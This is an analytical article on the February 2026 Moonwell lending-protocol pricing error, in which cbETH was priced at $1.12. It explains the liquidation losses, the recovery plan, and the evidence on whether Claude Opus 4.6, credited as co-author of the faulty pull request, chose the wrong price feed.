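# The Moonwell cbETH pricing error of February 2026 and the code co-authored by Claude

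## How did Moonwell come to value a $2,200 token at $1.12?

On 15 February 2026 Moonwell, a mid-sized lending service that runs on public blockchains, switched to a new set of price feeds. One of them priced cbETH, a token then worth about $2,200, at $1.12. Automated traders seized the collateral of people who had borrowed against cbETH, and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of unpaid loans, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a news report from that week. The code change behind the switch listed Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, so the error led to an argument about AI-written financial software.

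### Lending by smart contract

Moonwell is a set of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money by fixed rules. Its developers adapted them from Compound v2, an older lending system. According to Staking Rewards' *Moonwell cbETH*, depositors put tokens into a pool for each asset, borrowers draw on the pools, and the interest borrowers pay goes to the depositors. Moonwell runs on Moonbeam and on Base and Optimism, two networks that process transactions cheaply and settle them on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Protos, it held around $90 million at the time of the error, down from a peak of $380 million the previous August.

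A smart contract cannot check a borrower's credit or take anyone to court, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Each asset has a collateral factor, the share of its value that a borrower may owe. In a made-up case with a factor of 75%, ten cbETH at $2,200 each are worth $22,000 and support a debt of up to $16,500. The owner borrows $12,000 in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. If cbETH then falls to $1,500, the limit drops to $11,250, which is less than the debt. The position can now be liquidated, which means that anyone may repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount. Cryptonewz (2026) notes that bots do this work; the discount is their payment. In an ordinary market, this protects depositors because liquidators act while the collateral still covers the loan. If the collateral runs out before the loan is repaid, the unpaid remainder is called bad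 debt.

If each token is priced at $1.12 instead, the ten tokens in the same example count for $11.20, so even a $10 loan exceeds the limit.

Moonwell's lending contracts get their prices from another contract, the price oracle. The oracle uses price feeds from Chainlink, a service in which separate operators each report a value and a contract on the blockchain publishes the combined value.

Changing the oracle takes a vote. Holders of Moonwell's WELL token govern the protocol through votes on the blockchain and on Snapshot, an off-chain voting site, according to Moonwell's *Embracing the Superchain Vision*. A proposal that passes must then wait out a timelock, a compulsory delay before it takes effect. The security firm Halborn audited the contracts in the summer of 2023, and the code in its *Contracts V2 Updates* shows how the version at that time carried out a proposal after the delay.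 The governing contract checked that the delay had ended, read from the proposal which contracts to call and what data to send to each, and made the calls in order. If any call failed, the whole proposal failed. A call that installed the wrong price feed would not fail, because the call itself would be valid.

The risk manager, an outside firm that the protocol's voters appoint, can change the limits on new deposits and new borrowing without waiting for a vote. Moonwell Governance's proposal to launch on Optimism gave this power to the firm then in that post, through a role called "Cap Guardian". The role did not cover prices. Replacing an oracle in February 2026 required five days of voting and timelock, and according to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted by Protos, nobody could bypass them.

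### From ether to dollars

cbETH stands for Coinbase Wrapped Staked Ether. Ether, or ETH, is Ethereum's own currency, and its owners can stake it: they lock it up to help run the network and earn rewards in return. Locked ether is awkward to use for anything else, so Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, issues a token that represents a share of the ether staked through it and that people can trade or borrow against. The rewards do not arrive as extra tokens. Each cbETH instead becomes a claim on slightly more ether, and its value in ether creeps upward. By February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH.

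Pricing cbETH in dollars therefore takes two numbers that behave quite differently. The first is the cbETH/ETH rate, which moves slowly as rewards build up. The second is the dollar price of ether, which moves all day. Multiplying them gives a composite price:

cbETH/USD = cbETH/ETH × ETH/USD

With the values of that day, 1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200. (The ether price here is the one that the other two figures imply.)

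The oracle that went live on 15 February "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate," according to Moonwell's post-mortem. It did not multiply that rate by the dollar price of ether. The lending contracts, which calculate in dollars, treated the resulting 1.12 as a dollar amount. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) describes the error as a confusion of units, with $1.12 where the contract should have had 1.12 ETH. Ether was priced at $1,964, so the reported price was too low by a factor of 1,964, or about 99.95%.

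The feed worked correctly. Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, the public listing for the feed on Base, lists cbETH as the base asset and ETH as the quote asset, so the feed gives the price of cbETH in ether, not dollars. Other lenders correctly use the same feed alone. One market on Morpho lends WETH, which is ether in token form, against cbETH, and its oracle uses only this exchange rate. The market's page has shown one cbETH as 1.09 WETH. Collateral and debt in that market are both valued in ether, so the dollar price of ether would cancel out. But a Moonwell borrower can post cbETH and owe USDC, or the reverse, and the protocol must value both in a common currency to compare them.

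### Why Moonwell touched a working price

Until that evening Moonwell had priced cbETH properly. The change came out of a long effort to earn money from liquidations.

When an oracle publishes a lower price for some collateral, positions that were safe a second earlier can be liquidated, and traders race to buy the collateral at a discount. Chainlink's *Oracle Extractable Value (OEV) Explained* calls this profit oracle extractable value and says that much of it goes to the validators who order transactions, because traders bid up fees to get in first. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) studied 2,986 liquidation transactions across several networks and found that, in part of its sample, the median liquidation was the first transaction after the price update. The gap was considerably larger on Base and Optimism, where traders cannot see a public queue of pending transactions and have a harder time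 placing theirs right behind an update.

The money in these races comes out of the borrowers' collateral, and Moonwell's token holders wanted some of it for the protocol. An early proposal that passed, Moonwell Governance's *Additional revenue stream for Moonwell ecosystem via OEV implementation*, was meant to redirect liquidation profits from outside bots to the protocol's reserves, starting with a single market on Base. In December 2024 the holders voted on three competing designs, which PGov's *Evaluating OEV Solutions for Moonwell* compared. One bidder, the oracle company RedStone, stressed that its design needed no code changes and warned that designs which did could expose a lender to unforeseen risks. RedStone had a product to sell, but its warning looks fair in hindsight. The development firm Solidity Labs offered a contract that would wrap around Moonwell's existing Chainlink feeds.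 Solidity Labs promised minimal code changes, an audit by Halborn, and a rollout starting with the ether market on Optimism before expanding to other markets and networks.

The Solidity Labs wrapper went live on Base and Optimism in February 2025. *Upgrade Moonwell’s Liquidation Incentive Recapture on Optimism’s ETH/USD Market* (Connor, 2025) describes the mechanism. The wrapper sits between the feed and the lending contracts. When Chainlink publishes a new price, the wrapper keeps reporting the old one for ten seconds. A liquidator can pay Moonwell to release the new price early. The payment is a multiple of the tip that the liquidator adds to the network's base fee. If nobody pays, the new price comes through after the ten seconds and liquidations go ahead as before.

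Most liquidators waited rather than use the early release. By Connor's count, the wrapper on Base earned $7.00 of more than $537,000 in liquidation profits between February and early July 2025, and 223 of 7,515 liquidations used the early release. On Optimism it earned 55 cents. Connor worked for API3, which ran a rival system and was asking Moonwell to switch one market to it, so his choice of comparison was not neutral. The holders rejected the proposal, with 62% of votes against. Moonwell may also have changed its fees before 2026, and the figures do not show what it expected to earn from the later expansion.

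That expansion was MIP-X43, a governance proposal to switch on Chainlink OEV wrappers across Moonwell's core markets on Base and Optimism. A core contributor submitted the code for review in pull request 578, which covered all the markets that did not yet have a wrapper, including cbETH. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymously written article on a site that chronicles crypto losses, reports that the proposal passed with 99.1% in favour and was executed at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. From then on, the lending contracts took their cbETH price from the new configuration.

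### Where the second feed went

The post-mortem calls the mistake a "misconfiguration", which suggests that the multiplication existed elsewhere in Moonwell's code and the new setup did not use it. People usually describe the mistake as a missing multiplication, as Rekt does, which sounds more like a programmer forgot half of a formula.

Halborn's 2023 audit lists a file named ChainlinkCompositeOracle.sol, which is decent evidence that Moonwell had a contract for building composite prices more than two years before the error. The protocol's correct cbETH price up to 15 February must have come from something like it.

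Connor's proposal suggests why the new setup may have left out the composite price. It lists a lack of support for "hybrid feeds" among the wrapper's faults, and its example is the dollar price of wstETH, another token for staked ether, whose price has the same structure as cbETH's. A wrapper built for one Chainlink feed suits ether or USDC, because a single feed gives their price in dollars. For cbETH, whoever fills in the configuration has to choose what to put behind the wrapper, and the obvious Chainlink feed with cbETH in its name gives the exchange rate to ether. This explanation is an inference, because Connor was writing seven months earlier about a version of the wrapper that Moonwell may have revised since, and neither Protos nor Rekt identifies the step at which the composite price was left out.

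### Why 1.12 raised no alarm

A program that is missing a unit conversion will usually still compile, and several features of this system made the error especially hard to notice.

Solidity, the language of these contracts, has no type for "dollars per token" or "ether per token". A Chainlink feed returns a whole number and a count of decimal places, which the lending contract uses to place the decimal point. The unit appears in the feed's name and documentation but not in the number, so the contract handles 1.12 ether and 1.12 dollars the same way. Chainlink's listing has "Exchange Rate" in the heading and ETH as the quote asset, although it gives the product type as "Price".

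Chainlink feeds also return data in a common format, so one wrapper design can serve many markets. The shared format also means that a contract expecting dollars will accept a feed quoted in ether. The compiler reports no error, and a test that the price is above zero passes. A test that the price is recent also passes, because the exchange-rate feed was live and up to date.

A program could identify $1.12 as an error only by taking into account which token the price was for. Moonwell also handles EURC, a token that tracks the euro and so trades somewhat above a dollar, and $1.12 would be an unremarkable price for it. A single minimum price for all tokens, if set high enough to reject $1.12 for cbETH, would also have rejected it for EURC. Catching the error requires a check specific to cbETH, such as comparing its price with the one the old oracle had returned a minute earlier, or with the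 price of ether, which one cbETH should slightly exceed.

Moonwell had an earlier warning in November 2025, when one of its feeds valued wrsETH, another token tied to staked ether, at 1,649,934 ETH apiece, according to Rekt. Halborn wrote afterwards that the project had lacked guardrails to identify unrealistic prices. The cause was different, because the feed itself had gone wrong after a hack at another protocol, Balancer. But checking each new price against a sensible range would have caught both errors.

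## How did the wrong price become losses, and who was repaid?

According to Rekt, automated liquidators acted on the wrong price within the block that introduced it. (A block is a batch of transactions that a network processes together.) The liquidators took borrowers' cbETH for about a dollar a token. A smaller number of users borrowed cbETH, which now required almost no collateral.

### One liquidation, step by step

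In the earlier made-up example, with 10 cbETH and a collateral factor of 75%, a debt of $10,000 in USDC would be safe at the true price of $2,200, because the limit would be $16,500.

When a loan exceeds its limit, the lending contract works out how much collateral a liquidator gets for repaying part of it. *Compound V2*, a walkthrough of the code that Moonwell's developers adapted, gives a formula that comes down to this:

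collateral taken = debt repaid × bonus × price of borrowed asset ÷ price of collateral

The bonus is the liquidator's discount, written as a multiplier. (The full formula also converts the result into shares of the collateral pool, because liquidators receive shares rather than the tokens themselves.) Another rule, the close factor, limits how much of a debt one liquidation may repay. ljj (2024) quoted this rule from Moonwell's code in a code-audit contest submission, *`fixUser()` only fully liquidates and ignores Close Factor*, but without the percentage. News reports on the incident do not give Moonwell's settings either. The figures below therefore assume the usual Compound v2 values, a bonus of 8% and a close factor of 50%, which Carlos (2026) gives in *Why Compound V2's Close Factor Caps Liquidations at 50%*. They ignore any share of the collateral that the protocol keeps.

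The middle column shows a hypothetical case in which cbETH's market price has fallen to $1,300. In the right-hand column, the market price is still $2,200 and the oracle is wrong.

| | Real fall in price | False price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of cbETH in the contract | $1,300 | $1.12 |
| Value of 10 cbETH at that price | $13,000 | $11.20 |
| Borrowing limit at 75% | $9,750 | $8.40 |
| Debt the liquidator repays | $5,000 | $10.37 |
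| cbETH the liquidator takes | 4.15 | 10 |
| Market value of that cbETH | $5,400 | $22,000 |
| Debt remaining | $5,000 | $9,989.63 |
| Market value of remaining collateral | $7,600 | $0 |

After the real fall, the liquidator makes $400 and the borrower has a smaller loan that is back within its limit. At the false price, the liquidator receives 1.08 ÷ 1.12 = 0.96 cbETH for each dollar of debt repaid, so all ten tokens cost $10.37, or $1.04 each. This is consistent with the "roughly $1 of debt" per cbETH in CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026).

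The close factor limits the share of the debt that a liquidator may repay. This is meant to leave borrowers with part of their position, and it does after a real price fall. It did not protect them here because it does not limit the share of the collateral that a liquidator may take. In the example, the liquidator could have repaid up to $5,000 but needed to repay only $10.37 to take the collateral.

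The liquidator's profit of $21,989.63 is a loss to others, and how it is divided depends on whether the borrower repays the loan. The borrower still has the $10,000 from the loan but has no collateral left to recover by repaying. If the borrower doesn't repay, they lose $12,000 and the people who deposited USDC lose the other $9,989.63. A borrower who repays anyway bears the whole loss.

### Borrowing cbETH for almost nothing

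The lending contracts used the same price for cbETH debts as for cbETH collateral. Under the 75% factor, a user who deposited $100 in USDC could borrow $75 worth of cbETH. At $1.12 per token, that was about 67 cbETH, which had a market value of about $147,000. The user could then keep the cbETH and abandon the $100.

CoinDesk and Rekt report that a small group did this. Their loans would have looked healthy while the false price lasted, since $75 of debt against $100 of USDC is within the limit. Once the price was corrected, the same debt would have been worth $147,000, backed by only $100 of USDC. The loss falls on people who had deposited cbETH, because their tokens have left the pool.

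The wrong price also reduced the calculated value of older cbETH loans to about a two-thousandth of their real value. Under the same rules, those borrowers could have withdrawn nearly all their collateral, but neither account mentions anyone doing so.

### Bad debt and borrowers' losses

The protocol's bad debt came to $1,779,044.83. Rekt, which cites a public spreadsheet by Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, breaks it down across eleven assets. The largest amounts were $1,033,393 in cbETH, $478,998 in WETH and $232,584 in USDC. The other eight, including EURC, cbBTC (Coinbase's bitcoin token) and cbXRP, totaled about $34,000.

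The published figures do not separate the two routes, but the breakdown allows a rough estimate of the losses from each. People who post cbETH as collateral usually borrow something else, so most of the unpaid cbETH loans presumably belong to the users who borrowed at the false price. The bad debt in the other ten assets, about $746,000 in all, would then be what remained of the liquidated loans. On that reading, the users who borrowed at the false price caused 58% of the bad debt, though they were the smaller group. At $2,200 a token they took about 470 cbETH, and with a 75% collateral factor, about $700 of collateral would have been enough to borrow all of it.

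Borrowers' losses were first counted as the 1,096.317 cbETH that liquidators took, which CoinDesk valued at $2.44 million. A few days later, Moonwell's recovery proposal put the net loss at about $2.68 million across roughly 181 borrowers, an average of $14,800 each. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) reports that the proposal valued each borrower's lost cbETH at $2,200 a token and subtracted the debt that the liquidator repaid.

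The $2.68 million in borrowers' losses and the $1.78 million in bad debt overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The proposal's method gives the borrower in the example a loss of $21,989.63 even if that borrower keeps the $10,000 loan, and the unpaid part of the loan is counted again as bad debt. A better total is the roughly $3.7 million that other people gained, of which about $2.68 million went to the liquidators and $1.03 million to those who borrowed cbETH. If none of the liquidated borrowers repaid what they still owed, they bore about $1.9 million of this and depositors bore the rest.

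The two counts of borrowers' losses also disagree. At $2,200 each, 1,096.317 cbETH is worth $2.41 million, before subtracting any repaid debt. A net loss of $2.68 million requires at least 1,218 cbETH, about 122 more than the first count. The most likely explanation is that the second count covers a longer period. According to Rekt, liquidators took the 1,096 cbETH before Anthias Labs stepped in, and liquidations continued afterward. The review behind the proposal covers liquidations from 14 to 18 February. No source reconciles the numbers, so this explanation is a guess.

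The review's start date of 14 February is also odd, because the false price did not exist until the next day. The early start probably made little difference to the total, because in an ordinary liquidation the repaid debt is worth nearly as much as the collateral, so only the bonus would count as a net loss.

### Four minutes, then five days

Anthias Labs noticed the error four minutes after the new feed went live and cut the limits on new deposits and borrowing to 0.01, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*. This stopped new borrowing of cbETH.

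The caps did not stop the liquidations. The function that approves a liquidation in *Compound V2* checks that both markets are registered, that the borrower's debt is over the limit and that the repayment is within the close factor. It does not check the caps, because a liquidator makes no new deposit and takes out no new loan. Borrowers could in principle have avoided liquidation by repaying or adding other collateral, but hardly anyone would have had time to do so before the liquidators who acted in the first block.

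The caps came down within minutes, but the price could not be corrected until after the five-day vote and timelock. CoinDesk's statement that the error "lasted only minutes" is therefore true only of the time before the caps came down. Rekt reports that liquidations continued in the meantime, but not which positions were left to liquidate. They may have belonged to borrowers with a mix of collateral, whose other assets kept them within their limits at first.

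No published account gives the date of the correction. A proposal submitted on the evening of 15 February could not have taken effect before 20 February if it went through the full process. An article from 26 February describes the problem as corrected (Catenaa, 2026). The fix therefore probably took effect between 20 and 26 February.

### Was there an emergency stop?

Compound v2 has a way to stop liquidations. Before a liquidator receives any collateral, the code checks whether someone has paused seizures, and *Compound V2* describes this pause as an emergency control that works across all markets. Gauntlet (2023), a risk-management firm, explains who can use it in protocols with Compound's style of governance. An address called the pause guardian, usually a wallet that needs several people's signatures, can disable liquidations immediately, but enabling them again takes an ordinary vote.

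Moonwell's contracts descend from Compound v2, so they probably inherited this switch. The published accounts don't cover whether it worked on Base in February 2026, who controlled it, or whether anyone considered using it.

Moonwell had a second, more drastic override. Moonwell Governance's *Break Glass Guardian*, a proposal passed in 2022, set up a group of community members who could declare an emergency and transfer administrative control of parts of the protocol to another address. Halborn later listed both a pause guardian and a "break glass" function in its audit of Moonwell's cross-chain governance contracts. The function was still available in March 2026, at least for Moonwell's old deployment on the Moonriver network. When an attacker tried to pass a hostile proposal there, some people urged the team to use it, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance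 attack*.

This seems to conflict with the post-mortem, which said that nobody could bypass the vote and the delay. The override may not have covered the price oracle on Base, or the post-mortem may have been describing only the normal procedure, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

A pause on every market would have kept Moonwell from liquidating any loan for about five days, and a sharp fall in crypto prices during that time could have created new bad debt. Gauntlet describes pauses that apply to single assets, which would have been much less risky. The benefit would also have been modest, because so much of the damage had already happened. If the initial count of 1,096 cbETH ends when the caps were lowered, a pause at that moment would have saved about 122 cbETH, or roughly $270,000, which is still nearly as much as Moonwell later offered its borrowers up front.

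### The offer to borrowers

Moonwell's recovery proposal was on its governance forum by 19 February. It offered the liquidated borrowers about $310,000 immediately, split in proportion to their losses, and about $2.37 million later from the protocol's income. The first payment would cover 12% of their losses, an average of about $1,700 per borrower.

The $310,000 was to come from the Apollo treasury, which belonged to Moonwell's Moonriver deployment, a community with its own token, MFAM, and its own voters. Moonwell had closed the deployment on 29 January, after Chainlink decided to end its price feeds on that network. The proposal would merge the two communities by converting MFAM into staked WELL at a ratio of 1:1.5. In effect, MFAM holders would give up their treasury to pay for an error on a different network and receive a stake in Moonwell in return.

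Moonwell had little else to offer at that point. In November 2025, Fechuky proposed in *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves* that Moonwell use its reserves on Base, about $1.7 million, to cover bad debt from a market crash the month before. The proposal passed with 91.6% in favour. Users who lost money in February cited it as a precedent, according to Rekt, but the vote had already committed the reserves they would have wanted. It also left a separate shortfall of about $3.7 million, which Fechuky hoped to repay from future revenue, so others were already waiting to be repaid before the February borrowers.

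The Defiant wrote in August 2026 that a loss of $8.7 million was more than four times Moonwell's annualized revenue, which puts that revenue below $2.2 million a year. At that rate, repaying the February borrowers $2.37 million would have taken all of Moonwell's revenue for more than a year. The proposal also relied on income from the OEV wrappers, which had earned almost nothing in their first months.

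Reports differ on what the proposal's twelve-month period meant. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base*, an article written with AI assistance, says that repayments would run for up to a year. MEXC says that borrowers would collect their money through Sablier, a service that pays out tokens over time, and lose whatever they had not claimed after twelve months. MEXC's account seems more likely, given the revenue. It is also worse for borrowers, because they would have a deadline and Moonwell would not.

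The method of calculating losses also has a gap, since press accounts of it mention no deduction for debt that a borrower still owes. If Moonwell paid the borrower in the example $21,989.63 and the borrower never repaid the remaining loan, that borrower would end up almost $10,000 ahead. But the actual offer was 12 cents on the dollar, so few people were likely to be overpaid.

Depositors fared worse than borrowers in this plan. The reported terms cover borrowers who lost collateral to liquidators but do not mention people who had only deposited tokens and whose pool now contained unpaid loans.

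### What borrowers had received by late 2026

MEXC reports that the plan needed two votes. MFAM holders had to accept the recovery framework and the merger, and WELL holders then had to approve the treasury payment and the long-term commitment. No published report gives the result of either vote or records a payment to the borrowers.

Later news suggests that progress was slow. The attack on the Moonriver deployment in March relied on about 40 million MFAM tokens, which the attacker had bought for fractions of a cent each, so MFAM holders evidently still had their own votes a month after the proposal to absorb them. In late August, The Defiant described compensation for cbETH suppliers as "still unresolved". "Suppliers" seems to include the liquidated borrowers, who had supplied cbETH as collateral. A counter-proposal of 22 August argued that the money should come from the Moonwell Foundation's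 treasury instead of whatever remained in the reserves. Four days later, someone opened a forum thread about suppliers who had never been liquidated and still could not withdraw their tokens.

On 27 August an attacker took about $8.7 million from Moonwell by manipulating the price of another token, leaving a new group of people waiting for money. On 3 November a depositor in the cbBTC pool asked for a repayment plan and a fair queue for withdrawals, according to Basis Desk's *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026). In late September, Anthias Labs had estimated that deposits in that pool were about 22% backed.

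## What did Claude write, and why did no check catch the error?

The $1.12 price came from a wrong name in a configuration file. The *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) from the security firm BlockSec traces the error to ChainlinkOracleConfigs.sol, which set the price source for each market's new wrapper. For cbETH on Base, the file named `cbETHETH_ORACLE`, the exchange-rate feed, instead of the composite oracle, which already had the correct formula.

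Whether Claude made the mistake therefore depends on who or what chose that name, and no published source answers this.

### Pull request 578

According to Protos, the error entered the code with pull request 578. An earlier governance proposal, MIP-X38, had switched on wrappers for three feeds, and this pull request covered the rest. Rekt reports that the pull request changed four files.

A pull request consists of commits, saved batches of changes that each have a short message. At least one message here contained the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". Anthropic released that model on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, ten days before the faulty price went live. Published accounts do not date the pull request, but the vote and timelock took five days, so Moonwell must have submitted the proposal by about 10 February. If the credited work came before the vote,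 as Rekt's account implies, it was done within about five days of the model's release. Other commits in the pull request could be older.

Rekt attributes four changes to Claude:

- A fix to the validation of `int256` values. An `int256` is a whole number that can be negative, and Chainlink feeds report prices in this form.
- A try/catch around a call to `chainlinkOracle()`. A try/catch lets a program continue when a call fails, and this one let the script skip a second deployment when two configurations shared an oracle.
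- The removal of an unused import, a reference to a file that the code did not need.
- A test, `assertTrue(answer > 0)`, which fails if a feed reports a price of zero or less.

The last change matters because converting a negative number to a Solidity type that cannot hold negatives can produce an enormous positive number. A test that converts the price first would therefore accept a negative price. Rekt writes that the new test catches negative prices "properly", which suggests that the old one had this flaw.

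None of the four changes Rekt lists selects a price feed, so the list does not support Rekt's conclusion that "the AI made the error".

Claude's four changes look a lot like responses to a reviewer. GitHub, which hosts Moonwell's code, has an AI tool called Copilot that left four comments on this pull request, and the changes are the kind of small corrections that automated reviewers often request. If Claude was responding to those comments, the wrong feed was probably already in the code. But this is a guess based on little more than matching numbers, and Claude could have helped with the earlier commits too.

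### What a co-author line proves

The co-author line matches the one produced by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool adds this line to every commit by default, according to Velazquez (2026) in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*. The line names the Claude model that made the commit, according to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*.

Claude can commit code that it didn't write. According to DeployHQ's guide, a developer can ask the tool to "commit these changes", and it runs the ordinary commands for saving them. A developer who wrote every line by hand and asked Claude only to save the work would get the same credit line as one who had Claude write everything. The credit also covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show which parts Claude wrote.

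The absence of the co-author line would prove just as little, because developers can turn it off with a setting that Velazquez gives, and code copied from a chat window doesn't include it. Moonwell's contributor left the line in, and without it the incident might never have become an argument about AI.

Version-control software can show which commit introduced `cbETHETH_ORACLE` and whether that commit credited Claude, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the feed. Answering that would require the developer's prompts and Claude's replies, which Moonwell has not published.

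Some accounts claim more than this evidence supports. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that Claude "co-authored faulty code". The page labels its summary as AI-generated. *The Moonwell Oracle Exploit*, by an anonymous blogger called ohmygod, presents a code sample with the second feed missing as the sort of thing an AI generates. That sample is a made-up reconstruction, not Moonwell's code. BlockSec identifies the faulty entry but not who wrote it. The contributor may have typed it, Claude may have suggested it, or either may have copied it from older code.

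Moonwell had added instructions for AI agents to its code. Moonwell's *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper*, a commit that was public by November 2025, adds a 321-line instruction file for an agent to use "when writing or reviewing solidity code". Most of the file is generic. It lists topics such as "Oracle security" and "Fork testing", sets a target of 100% test coverage, and includes a sample completion message that reports an audit with no critical issues. It includes an instruction to read Moonwell's documentation but none on pricing staked-ether tokens. The same commit adds a file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads for a project's standing instructions. It contained one rule, about the ID number to give new proposals. Moonwell may have expanded both files by February, and no account establishes whether the contributor used either file for pull request 578.

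### Three reviews of the same code

Claude had the first chance to notice the error. Anthropic advertised Opus 4.6 as having "better code review and debugging skills to catch its own mistakes". The files Claude read and the contributor's instructions are not public, so it is unclear what it could have noticed in this case.

Moonwell's address list for Base, elsewhere in the repository, contained a useful clue. The November commit adds two entries to it for wrsETH, another staked-ether token: `CHAINLINK_wrsETH_ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE` and `CHAINLINK_wrsETH_COMPOSITE_ORACLE`. Anyone who saw this pair, human or AI, would have had reason to ask where the composite oracle for cbETH was. And if Rekt's list is right, Claude was editing the price test, the natural place for a check that would have exposed the error.

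Copilot reviewed all four changed files, presumably including the one with the faulty entry, but none of its comments pointed out the error. A reviewer who reads only the changed text sees a real feed's name where the code expects a feed. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know that Moonwell needs a dollar price and that this feed doesn't give one. The name `cbETHETH_ORACLE` hints at the problem because it combines two currencies, neither of which is the dollar. But it also ends in "ORACLE", which for wrsETH was the label on the composite source.

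Human reviewers had the same text and presumably knew more about Moonwell. Rekt reports that the pull request passed human review but not how many people took part or how long they spent. The change covered many markets at once, and a single feed is correct for an asset like ether or USDC, so the cbETH entry would have looked much like the entries around it. Still, Moonwell's developers had dealt with this kind of price only three months earlier, in the November commit that marked the old composite oracle for wrsETH as deprecated and added a new one.

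Protos also reports that observers pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed more than 1,000 commits in the previous week. That is over 140 a day, too many for anyone to read closely unless most were small. A commit can change as little as one character, and the total does not show how much attention this pull request got.

### The test that 1.12 passed

Tests had a better chance than reviewers of catching the error, because they run the code and can check the resulting price. Moonwell had unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time, and integration tests, which check that the pieces work together. These were in a separate pull request, so a reviewer of pull request 578 would have had to look there to see which cases they covered. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy pointed out that "there was no test case for price sanity".

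The test that Rekt credits to Claude passes at 1.12, as it would if cbETH were priced at a cent or a million dollars.

A test that would have failed needs a fork, a private copy of the live blockchain on which developers can carry out a proposal without affecting anyone. The main part takes four lines. They are written here for Foundry, a common testing toolkit for Solidity, with simplified names:

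```solidity
uint256 oldPrice = oracle.getUnderlyingPrice(cbETHMarket);
executeProposal();
uint256 newPrice = oracle.getUnderlyingPrice(cbETHMarket);
assertApproxEqRel(newPrice, oldPrice, 0.05e18); // at most 5% apart
```

With the values from 15 February, the new price is 99.95% below the old one, so the last line fails. Even a limit of 90% would have caught the error. In a correct switch, the two prices should be almost identical because both setups use the same market data at the same moment.

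This test can run over every market in a loop, and whoever writes it doesn't need to know anything about cbETH. ohmygod proposes comparing the oracle's price with a market price calculated from the two Chainlink feeds instead. That comparison works for a new market, which has no old price, and it can reveal that the old price was wrong. But whoever writes the test has to know that cbETH needs two feeds, which is what the configuration got wrong. This mistake is easy to make. In ohmygod's own sample code, the multiplication appears only in a comment, and the line of code beside it reads a single feed.

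Moonwell could also have run the comparison on the live blockchain. MIP-X43 could have ended with a call that compared each new price with the old feed and failed if the gap was large. One failed call cancels a whole proposal, at least in the 2023 version of the governing contract, so the failure would have undone the switch within the same transaction, before any liquidator could act.

ohmygod suggests a permanent version, a circuit breaker that rejects any large change from the last known price. This is riskier. In a real crash it could block liquidations at the moment when depositors most need them. A check that runs only when Moonwell replaces a feed avoids this problem, because a crash would move the old and new prices together.

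### The audit and the vote

Moonwell also cited an audit by Halborn for this change, but no published account gives the audit's scope. Halborn's 2023 report gives an idea of what such an audit covers. In that audit, one engineer spent four weeks reviewing named files and pull requests and reported 21 findings, none of them critical. The audit excluded later features and "financial-related attacks".

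Those files included the two contracts that read and combine prices. An auditor could have found no fault in either contract, and Moonwell could still have connected cbETH to the wrong source. Likewise, an audit of the wrapper alone would not cover the feeds that Moonwell later put behind it. The 2023 scope also lists three files named after governance proposals, so Halborn did sometimes look at more than the contracts themselves. Halborn missed the error if the later audit covered the equivalent file for MIP-X43 and its configuration, but if the audit covered only the wrapper, the error was out of scope.

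After the reviews, token holders approved the proposal almost unanimously. To find the error, a voter would have had to locate the contract call that set the cbETH feed, follow it to the wrapper, and check which Chainlink feed the wrapper used. Few token holders could do this, and probably even fewer would have taken the time.

Reading the new wrapper's price during the vote would have been an easier way to catch the error. The proposal had to specify the wrapper's address, so the wrapper almost certainly existed on Base by then, and anyone could have queried it for free and received 1.12. Anthias Labs noticed the problem within minutes of the price going live, so it was not hard to see for someone watching prices. Moonwell had five days to make the same check in advance. Ohtamaa argued that a human deployer should carry out manual checks as part of the governance process, and according to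 Rekt nobody did.

### Asking Claude to find the error

Ohtamaa, who doubted that Claude was to blame, also ran a small trial after the incident. He gave Claude the pull request, asked it to "check what oracle address is incorrect and why", and told it that the mistake made the ETH rate wrong. According to Rekt, he concluded that an automated integration test suite catches such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Rekt does not report Claude's answer.

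Even a correct answer would reveal little about how Claude would have done as a reviewer in February. Claude knew from the prompt that there was an error, that it was in an oracle address and that it affected a price involving ether, so it only had to look through the addresses for one that did not fit. A reviewer without those hints has to consider everything else that might be wrong with the code and be willing to conclude that nothing is. A correct answer would show at most that the pull request contained enough information for Claude to find the fault once it knew where to look.

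A better trial would use a prompt that requests an ordinary review without mentioning a mistake, and would run it many times because Claude's answers vary. It would also include pull requests with no errors, since otherwise a model that questioned every feed would get a perfect score. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for pull request 578.

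## Was this a failure of AI-written code?

The claim that Claude caused the loss goes back to Pashov, a smart contract auditor. On 17 February, two days after the error, he posted that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was "the first hack of vibe-coded Solidity code" (quoted in ForkLog, 2026). His evidence was the co-author line, which does not show who chose the wrong feed.

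Pashov soon retreated, adding that a human decides what to do with the AI's code and reviews it, possibly along with a security auditor. He later told the news site Cointelegraph that a senior developer could have made the same mistake and that the real problem was testing. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* also records his change of tone. He also corrected himself about Moonwell's checks, since the team had unit and integration tests and cited an audit by Halborn. He still complained that the tests were not rigorous enough, which would be a fair criticism whoever wrote the code.

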